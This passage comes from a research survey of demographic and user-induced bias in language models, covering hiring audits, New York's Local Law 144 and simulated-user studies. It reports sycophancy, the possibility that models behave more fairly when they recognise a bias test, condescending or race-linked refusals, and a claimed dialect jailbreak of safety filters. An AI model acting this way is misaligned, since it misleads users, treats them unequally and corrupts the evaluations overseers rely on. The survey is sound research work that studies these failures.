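| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit, which set the component along **u** to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Both edits require access to the model's activations, so an employer using a model through an ordinary API can't apply them. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description.

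In these experiments, the weights and résumés stayed the same while the surrounding text changed. The increase in the gap is therefore implementation bias, even if the associations behind it came from training.

### Five newer models and 36 null results

Vohra and Ravikiran reached a very different result in September 2026, when they tested a claim in Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) that the form of the question can reverse a bias. In Lukk's study, 14 models judged requests for financial aid. When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants.

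Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each domain had 12 basic applications, which appeared under 40 names. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists of four. None of the 36 planned contrasts, which covered four demographic comparisons for each domain and question format, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

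This null result is stronger in some domains and formats than in others. The table shows the difference between Black and White applicants' ratings, with 95% intervals, and the limits of the ranking test.

| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating difference, out of 5 points | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) |
| Ranking penalty for Black applicants | Rules out more than 0.052 positions | Reliably detects only 0.132 or more | Reliably detects only 0.232 or more |

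In all three domains, the ratings data exclude an advantage as large as the 0.09 points in the aid study. The rankings data exclude a penalty as large as the aid study's only in hiring, so the null result for rankings is inconclusive in lending and triage. The yes-or-no decisions in hiring differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

The ratings are also consistent with a small advantage for Black applicants. The intervals for hiring and lending both exclude zero before correction. The lending interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.0025, which is above the threshold of about 0.0014 that the correction sets when only one of 36 results is strong. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could interpret the ratings as a small, consistent effect. An advantage of 0.047 points would mean one extra point for about every 21 applications.

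A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic trait suggested by the names. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine lists. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the position effect is not reliably larger.

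### What happens when a model cannot declare a tie

The prompts in that audit let the models give equal ranks. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show how much allowing equal ranks matters. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on community activities and interests that suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Nine open models then compared the résumés in pairs.

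When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also favored résumés with an extra section, whatever it contained, choosing those with a culturally neutral section about 65% of the time and those with a section that suggested a cultural background 59–63% of the time. Against a résumé with Anglo-Australian cues, forced choice produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. This apparent disadvantage disappeared when ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

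Forcing a model to choose between candidates can turn a slight preference into a gap in selection rates that would normally be alarming. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as initial evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*). Suppose, as an invented example, that a model compares 100 pairs, each with one candidate from each group, and considers 94 of the pairs equal. If it can declare ties and both candidates then advance, a 2–4 split of the other six pairs gives selection rates of 96% and 98%, a ratio of 0.98. If it has to choose, and a slight preference for one style of writing decides most of the close cases, the split could be 28 to 72, a ratio of 0.39.

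This ratio is not a valid measure of how differently the model values the candidates. But an employer with one interview slot has to break ties somehow, and software that forbids ties would reject real applicants for reasons as arbitrary as their place in the list. Letting the model report ties and then choosing at random would avoid that. The result also limits what Vohra and Ravikiran can conclude. They did not test forced rankings, so part of the reversal in the aid study may come from forcing the models to choose.

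### Six answer formats for the same résumé

Besides whether to allow ties, the format of a model's answer can also vary. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six formats: a pass/fail decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. The study tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had a baseline résumé that met every requirement and 14 variants with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed a sample of the résumé pairs and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments.

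A useful screening tool should give a lower mark to a candidate who lacks three required qualifications. The table shows the share of jobs in which such a candidate received a lower mark.

| Model | Pass/fail | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

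The pass/fail format missed most of these changes in two models. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the removals, but it still shortlisted every version of the résumé. Scores were more sensitive but not comparable between models: the cutoff that best matched a model's own pass/fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the checklist, the models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26% to 87%.

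An audit can find no bias simply because the tool hardly distinguishes between candidates. If a model's pass/fail answer barely responds to missing qualifications, it probably won't respond to a name either. Chen and Xiao had this problem too, since most of the models they tested shortlisted everyone, which left no differences to measure.

Comparisons depended heavily on order, but in the opposite direction from what Vohra and Ravikiran found. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. In Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker résumé in second place usually beat a stronger one in first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best in last place. The two audits used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear what reversed the effect. An employer can't assume that the top of the list is favored, but it can run each comparison in several orders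 and combine the results.

Roy and colleagues also tested whether names affected the 0–100 scores. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no statistically significant difference. Individual scores could still differ, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But such examples come from a very large number of comparisons, and some gaps went the other way.

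In tests using 400 names common among US racial and ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's overall conclusion of "little or no bias" therefore fits the other three models better than Nemotron-3-Ultra.

### Why the audits disagree

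The audits test different things, and a model can favor a group in one and not in another. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave higher estimates for the men, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it played an ordinary or a senior recruiter. The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one acting as a senior recruiter.

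Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in models from 2023 and 2024. Overall, these models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered her less money.

Karvonen and Marks asked for yes-or-no decisions about résumés, as did Vohra and Ravikiran, so different questions cannot fully explain the differences in results. Their audits differ in at least four other ways.

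The five models in the September audit are more recent than those Karvonen and Marks used, and developers may have reduced the bias. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this, since none of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap.

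The trend is not uniform. Nine of those 13 models favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also found a gap of 1.04 points in Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models in the September audit. Both results could be right, because a gap of that size in one model out of five would change the pooled figure by only about 0.2 points, which the September audit could easily have missed. But the model's age cannot explain why only one audit detected a gap in it.

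The reversal since GPT-3.5 is also relevant to where bias comes from. If models simply copied the hiring patterns economists have measured, they should favor White applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that later preference training pushed models the other way and then closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the models also differ in pretraining data and design, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

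**Minimal and realistic prompts.** Vohra and Ravikiran used prompts of a few sentences with no company details. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with short prompts, so the two audits agree where their conditions are most similar. Prompt detail is the explanation with the best direct evidence, because the gap grew when the same models received more context. Short prompts do not always produce null results, however. Gao and colleagues supplied little more than a job posting and a profile, and most of the models they tested showed gaps.

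Context can also have the opposite effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the wording of job advertisements given to six small open models. Words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's gender or race outright, and in the main gender test the job titles changed along with the wording. The results don't show how a large model would respond to names, but they suggest that "realistic context" covers many variables with different effects.

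Reasoning may also affect the results. The September audit tested models with reasoning switched off where possible. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, Black applicants' rating advantage in hiring shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

**Recognition of tests.** A model might behave more fairly when a prompt looks like a bias test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among aid claimants. When the claimants differed only in a name that signaled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When their circumstances also differed, disguising the test, it did so only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the hardship differed, so Lukk concluded that the equal splits were specific to race and gender.

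Vohra and Ravikiran used applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood as a control. This is a better control than varying the cause of someone's hardship, which may be relevant to an aid decision, whereas a hobby is not. Their models gave tied ranks to all of these applications, as they did to all applications that differed only in name. The ties could therefore mean that the models treat equivalent applications equally without suspecting a test. However, the models may still have recognized the tests, since they usually described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests too.

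Recognition of fairness tests is a weak explanation for the rest of that audit's results. When asked an open question about the purpose of a request, the models labeled 2% of the disguised lists and none of the single applications as fairness tests, and those conditions also showed no significant gap. When the question was multiple choice, the models labeled 70% of the disguised lists as fairness tests, but also 74% of placebo lists with no demographic contrast, so the options themselves seem to have prompted the answer. A model's later explanation of a request may also differ from what influenced its decision.

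**Choice of names.** Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names as Lukk, so names cannot explain why those two studies differ, though they could explain differences from other audits. Gao and colleagues chose distinctively Black or White names, which may be a stronger signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* drew names from three lists and compared them with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that this comparison covered 14.8 million prompts and that the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

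Bias sometimes enters mainly through names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, and women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. Instructing the models to ignore gender barely reduced this effect, but removing the name nearly eliminated it. However, GPT-4o's safety filter refused 42% of the prompts without names.

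Other parts of a résumé can give similar information. When names and languages provided no clue, the models in Chen and Xiao's study still identified the intended background 76% of the time. But any common effect on their scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

Separating these four explanations would take an experiment with every combination of two model generations, two kinds of prompt, two name lists, and obvious or disguised tests, for a total of 16 conditions. Until someone runs it, the September audit is good evidence that five recent models show little bias by name in short hiring prompts, but it doesn't show that they would remain fair in an employer's own software.

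### What bias-audit rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 was an early attempt to make employers test hiring software. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

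The law applies to the tool, not to the language model inside it. Its definition of the tool, as CIO Dive quotes it, begins with "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics. A system prompt, an answer format and a rule for breaking ties can all be part of that process, so it makes sense to audit the configured system, and a vendor's fairness score for the underlying model would not be enough.

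Under the rule the city published in 2023, the auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio for women is 0.85. The figures normally come from real applicants, so they reflect the tool as employers use it. But the applicants may differ in qualifications, and the ratio alone, unlike a correspondence test, cannot show whether changing a name would change a decision.

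The rule also lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. This could mislead because, as Karvonen and Marks' results show, one employer's system may behave differently from the others in the pool if that employer adds a description of its culture and tells the model to accept only the top 10%. An annual audit could also miss a change to the system prompt made a month later.

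New York City's Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). Enforcement, which began in July 2023, has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city had not adequately reviewed employers' bias audits, and that it agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

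Other rules rely less on a single yearly test. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited discriminatory uses. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk and, as Gao and colleagues note, calls for ongoing monitoring as well as an initial assessment. In principle, monitoring could catch a bias that appears only after an employer changes its prompt.

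## Simulated-user experiments

The hiring audits changed details about an applicant, but a model's answer can also depend on the user. To measure this, researchers write or generate messages from simulated users, send them to a model with fixed weights and settings, and compare the replies. Users can influence a model through what they say, such as stating a mistaken belief, or through who they appear to be, such as writing in a particular dialect. Dialect usually gives the model no reason to change its answer, while a mistaken belief gives it some reason to reconsider.

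### Leading questions, anchors and sycophancy

A leading question suggests its own answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on leading questions that, like its title, end by asking for agreement. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates toward it. For example, a user who asks whether a new kitchen will cost more than $50,000, and then asks for an estimate, may get a higher figure than a user who first mentioned $10,000.

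Sycophancy is agreement with a user's beliefs even when the evidence is against them. For example, a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies that it is Sydney, and the model apologizes and agrees. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) calls this factual sycophancy. In opinion sycophancy, a model that began neutral adopts the user's opinion. To produce both kinds, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write an opening exchange, added an objection from a list of ten stock phrases, and had GPT-5 judge whether the model gave in. A human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of these judgments.

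Recent models still give in to users often, but the rate varies too much between tests for a single figure to describe a model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the written reasoning of models that accept images as well as text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 0.9% on one dataset and over 70% on another. Pooled rates were 40–52% for that model, 43–45% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 17–24% for Gemini 3 Flash. More forceful users did not always have more influence. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 30.8% when the user plainly stated the error and 9.7% when the user expressed conviction.

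### When a model should give way

Giving way is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model gives answer A a 55% chance of being right and answer B 45%, and users who volunteer an answer to such questions are right 70% of the time. When a user says B, the odds in favor of B become

(0.45 / 0.55) × (0.70 / 0.30) = 1.9

This gives B a probability of about 66%, so the model should switch to B. If the model had started with 95% confidence in A, the probability of B would reach only 11%, and switching would be sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that some of what researchers count as sycophancy reflects a model's uncertainty.

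Uncertainty does seem to affect whether a model adopts a user's false belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tracked answers before and after a user stated such a belief. With reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's became wrong answers that matched the belief. Reasoning was associated with a higher rate of these changes in all three models tested. An unsure model may have grounds to defer to the user, but extra reasoning should help it spot the error. For initially correct answers, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

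Researchers can also exclude questions that a model can't reliably answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly even when the options were reordered. Wrong opinions from the user still changed some of these answers, and changed more when the user gave an opinion over several rounds. The measure is strict, because a question counts as sycophantic if even one of the wrong opinions changes the answer. *SPINE* (2026) is a newer test of similar pressure over several rounds.

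### Why a neutral message matters

Many experiments compare a plain question with the same question plus a biased remark. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) added statements to reasoning and finance questions that expressed either confirmation bias, which favors information that fits what a person already believes, or availability bias, which gives too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Accuracy fell in all four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the biased prompts were also longer, and an irrelevant sentence might have lowered accuracy too.

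Weerasekara and colleagues designed their August 2026 experiment to separate these effects. They used nine cognitive biases, including anchoring, loss aversion and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take or what it will cost). Each scenario came in two versions, one neutral and one meant to provoke a bias in the model, and the bias score reflected how differently the model answered them. Every scenario ran under three conditions:

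- **No prior turn:** The model saw only the scenario.
- **Neutral turn:** An unbiased message from the user came first.
- **Biased turn:** A message expressing one of the nine biases came first.

Pairing each of nine model biases with each of nine user biases, with 300 scenarios per pair, gives 24,300 prompts. A language model wrote the users' messages, and three models checked that each one sounded natural and expressed the intended bias. Their ratings agreed only moderately.

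The three conditions yield two effects, which add up to the total:

presence effect = score with neutral turn − score with no turn

content effect = score with biased turn − score with neutral turn

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.350 with no prior turn, 0.436 with a neutral turn and 0.401 with a biased one. The presence effect is 0.436 − 0.350 = 0.086, an increase of about a quarter. The content effect is 0.401 − 0.436 = −0.035. The total effect is their sum, 0.051. The table gives the results for all eight models, with the effects calculated from unrounded scores.

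| Model | Score with no turn | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
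| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

In five of the eight models, the total effect has the opposite sign from a statistically significant content effect. Comparing only the first and last conditions can therefore misrepresent the effect of users' biases. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.051 between these conditions, but a neutral message raised it by more, so the rise can't be attributed to the user's bias. For GPT-4o, the comparison would suggest that users' biases had no effect, because two opposite effects cancel out. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would suggest that users' biases made the model less biased, although their content made it more so.

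A builder who wants to know how a model behaves in conversation needs the total effect, because real conversations contain earlier messages. The content effect is more useful for deciding whether to warn users about their own biases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the content effect is an average in which many increases and decreases cancel out, since the biased content lowered the score in 30.6% of cases and raised it in 26.4%.

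### Why users' biases did not seem to spread

Weerasekara and colleagues found no sign that users passed their specific biases to any of the eight models, as would happen if a loss-averse user made a model more loss-averse in particular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the content effect averaged −0.020 when the user's bias matched the one the scenario tested and −0.026 when it didn't, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.79). These figures come from averages for each pair of biases, so they differ from the −0.035 above.

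Scores depended more on which bias was being tested than on which bias the user's message contained. Scores for the planning fallacy tended to rise whatever the user had said, while scores for the bandwagon effect (following the majority) tended to fall. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias makes a trained model respond more cautiously, and that planning messages don't have this effect because their optimism is subtle, but they did not test this explanation.

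The way they describe the score allows another explanation. It compares the sizes of two errors, one for each version of the scenario:

score = (error in provoking version − error in neutral version) / larger error

The bias score can fall even when a user pushes both of a model's answers further from the truth. Suppose the right answer is 40 days in both versions, and the model answers 40 in the neutral version and 50 in the provoking one. The errors are 0 and 10, so the score is 1. If a user then insists on 70 days and the answers become 60 and 70, the errors are 20 and 30, and the score drops to 0.33.

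A negative content effect could therefore hide the kind of influence that the sycophancy tests detect. The paper's appendix describes a different score that would avoid this problem, because it marks each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 against an answer key. The paper treats the two scores as equivalent, but they would disagree in this example. The lack of matching is therefore weak evidence that users don't pass their biases on to models.

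The eight models, all from 2024, are also no longer current. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed the usual pattern, so newer models may not follow it. The three-condition design is more likely to remain useful than the numerical results.

### Real conversations before factual questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied the effect of a user's apparent identity by placing each of 8,011 real conversations, between 1,396 people and various chatbots, before the same set of new questions. These asked, for example, whether the user should see a doctor about a symptom, had a certain legal right or qualified for a government benefit. The questions were meant to have answers that don't depend on the user's demographic group, and a doctor checked the medical ones for this. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered yes or no, or recommended a starting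 salary.

One measure was the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between groups. About 5% of questions would show such a difference by chance. In some applications, the share was over 50% when comparing Black users with White users, and women with men.

The average differences were much smaller. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, but the largest gap was just over $400. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, and less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. For gender and ethnicity, most of the charted effects on yes-or-no answers are within about 0.1 in log-odds, which would change a 50% probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

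The 50% figure also comes partly from how the researchers chose questions. For medicine and law, they picked the ones on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. A patient with an obvious emergency would probably get the same advice whatever their earlier messages looked like.

Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to the way people talk, but their design can't separate style from subject matter. Different groups may have discussed different topics, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so the effect of race is hard to separate from that of region. A follow-up study could rewrite every conversation in the same plain style and measure how much of the difference remains.

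### Dialect and stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) directly compared dialect with stated identity. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"; in other versions, "White" or "Singaporean" replaced "Black". The remaining requests had no introduction and used African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), Singaporean English ("Eh, I need help with this leh") or standard English.

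Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were explicit refusals. The rest were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. The percentages below are based on an assumed total of about 2,200 prompts per condition, and the second row is an average derived from Haq and Saldías's totals.

| Request to Gemma | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
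|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 29% |
| States that the user is White or Singaporean (average) | 424 | 19% |
| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English | 16 | 1% |

In Haq and Saldías's statistical model, stating that the user was Black raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that the user was White. This is good evidence that stated race affects Gemma's refusals. Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect avoids triggering safety filters that react to identity words. The counts don't support this for African American English, which produced slightly more soft refusals than standard English without an introduction. Most of the drop in refusals came from leaving out the introduction.

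A request that mentioned only the user's job would have served as the neutral condition and shown how much of the 19% for White and Singaporean users comes from stating any personal detail at all. Many soft refusals may not involve safety filters, since a model that receives half a sentence could reasonably ask for the rest. Other effects were small. Leaving out the stated identity made completions more similar to Wikipedia's text by an average of only 0.015, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

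Dialect had a much larger effect in a deployed product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts. Software had rewritten Amazon's own sample questions in five dialects, and some versions also had typing errors. When a question about a specific product included the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave a wrong answer 6 times out of 108 (6%). When the question left out "is", as the grammar of African American and Singaporean English allows, Rufus was wrong 25 times out of 36 (69%). It searched for other products instead of answering.

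The cause could be the language model or the software that decides when to search. Either way, Amazon could probably fix much of the problem by training or testing the system on this one grammatical pattern.

Harvey and colleagues generated their own text because they distrusted an existing dataset, which pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers often made the tweets more formal, and in over 10% of the pairs the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had used this dataset in an influential 2024 experiment, in which models associated writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more criminality than writers of standard English. Some of the prejudice they measured could therefore be due to swearing or informality.

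### Education and command of English

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. The drops in accuracy were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

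Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. One reply from Claude described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although Claude answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and judged 44% of them condescending or mocking. These refusals cause allocative harm by withholding answers, and some also cause representational harm by mocking the user's speech.

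A biography also adds text, so the comparison with no biography has the weakness Weerasekara and colleagues identified. The highly educated users are a better control. Among them, country made essentially no difference to the performance of GPT-4 and Llama 3, while Claude did worse for users from Iran. Performance fell most for users with both low education and foreign origin.

These models are old, but recent ones show a related problem even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) derived 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help that varied in English fluency. They found that 34 open models mirrored users' vocabulary and argument structure, but not their misspellings. The least fluent requests also got noticeably worse answers than the most fluent. People who ask for help because they struggle with written English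 may therefore get weaker writing back.

Users who switch to their own language can also get worse answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports lower-quality answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model graded the answers, so the researchers checked whether it was biased against Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

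Much of this gap probably comes from data bias, which the user's choice of language exposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the advantage of English to the Western origin of most training data. It cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

### Studies that found equal access or small differences

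*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi et al., 2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of eight kinds of user. A typical request began by describing the user, for example as a younger male immigrant professional. Neither model refused any of the 30 requests for any user, and their answers were similar in length.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also looked for differences in tone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", for younger men than for older US-born women. The difference between younger US-born men and older US-born women was 0.33 (p = 0.012), or about one extra hedging word in every two or three answers. They compared 28 pairs of users on four measures in two models, making 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and they did not correct for this, so the differences in tone may not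 be real. The finding of equal access is more reliable, although requests for career advice are seldom the kind that models refuse.

Dialect doesn't always affect models' responses either. Kearney and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models recommended similar universities and places to live to users of African American English and standard English. Effects in this literature range from none to the 69% error rate in Rufus, and the largest come from weaknesses in particular systems.

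### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users give researchers more control but are less realistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the questions identical across user biographies, but they acknowledge that language models wrote most of the biographies and tended toward caricature. Real users also rarely describe their background before asking a question. Kearney and colleagues used real conversations, but couldn't control the topic. Harvey and colleagues used software that changes grammar but largely leaves vocabulary alone. They say such tests reveal bias against text in a dialect, which is different from bias against its speakers.

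A simulated test also doesn't show how often a problem arises in real use. If a shopper leaves out "is" in a quarter of questions, then at Rufus's error rates about 22% of the answers the shopper gets would be wrong, compared with 6% for someone who always includes it. A shopper who seldom leaves it out would hardly notice a difference. People also switch between dialects, and some write more formally to a chatbot than to a friend.

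Most of these simulated users follow a script too. A real shopper who gets a list of the wrong jackets can rephrase the question, which takes time but solves the problem, but a person who gets a wrong answer to a science question may never find out. Harvey and colleagues think it is best to recruit speakers of each dialect to write the prompts. If each volunteer wrote the same request in two dialects, researchers could keep the topic fixed without relying on caricature.

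### When adapting to a user is right

A model should adapt its responses to the user. For example, it should answer in the user's language, explain terms the user doesn't seem to know, and take the user's country into account when the question is about law. It is difficult to distinguish these adaptations from unequal treatment.

It helps to ask whether the user's words bear on what is true, on what the user wants or on neither. A user who reports a new symptom gives evidence, so the medical advice should change. A user who asks for a short answer expresses a preference. A user who leaves out "is" does neither, and should get the same washing instructions as anyone else. Limited schooling may justify explaining an answer more simply, but not changing or withholding it.

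The mirroring that Zhou and colleagues found could be right or wrong depending on the request. It would suit someone who wants a toast to sound like them, but not someone who asks for a cover letter in polished English because their own English is imperfect.

### How a user "introduces" a bias

A user's false belief biases the output only if the model accepts it. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model disagrees, the output does not repeat the error. Sycophantic error is therefore an interaction effect that requires both the user's false belief, which determines the direction of the error, and the model's acceptance of it.

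African American English grammar allows "is" to be left out, so a user who omits it in that dialect has not made an error. The omission becomes a disadvantage only because of how the system responds. The resulting bias is called "user-introduced" because the experiment varied the user's input, not because the user is at fault.

The model's contribution to bias is clearest when different models receive the same prompts. Gemma produced 630 soft refusals when users said they were Black, and Qwen produced none. Similarly, OpenAI changed only the model when it withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

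These experiments can't show which stage of training supplied the model's share of the bias, because they hold the weights fixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both prejudice in the training data and preference training, in which raters may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026) that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, which is some evidence that later training plays a role. Running the same simulated users on versions of a model saved before and after preference training would show how much that stage adds.

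## Experiments with human participants and feedback loops

The experiments described so far end with a model's output. Experiments with human participants measure how much of the model's bias carries over into the decisions people make after reading that output. Those decisions, along with the text and ratings that people produce, can later become training data.

### Automation bias in résumé screening

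Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion in place of one's own judgment, even when the suggestion is wrong. It matters in hiring because employers often rely on human review as a safeguard. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024.

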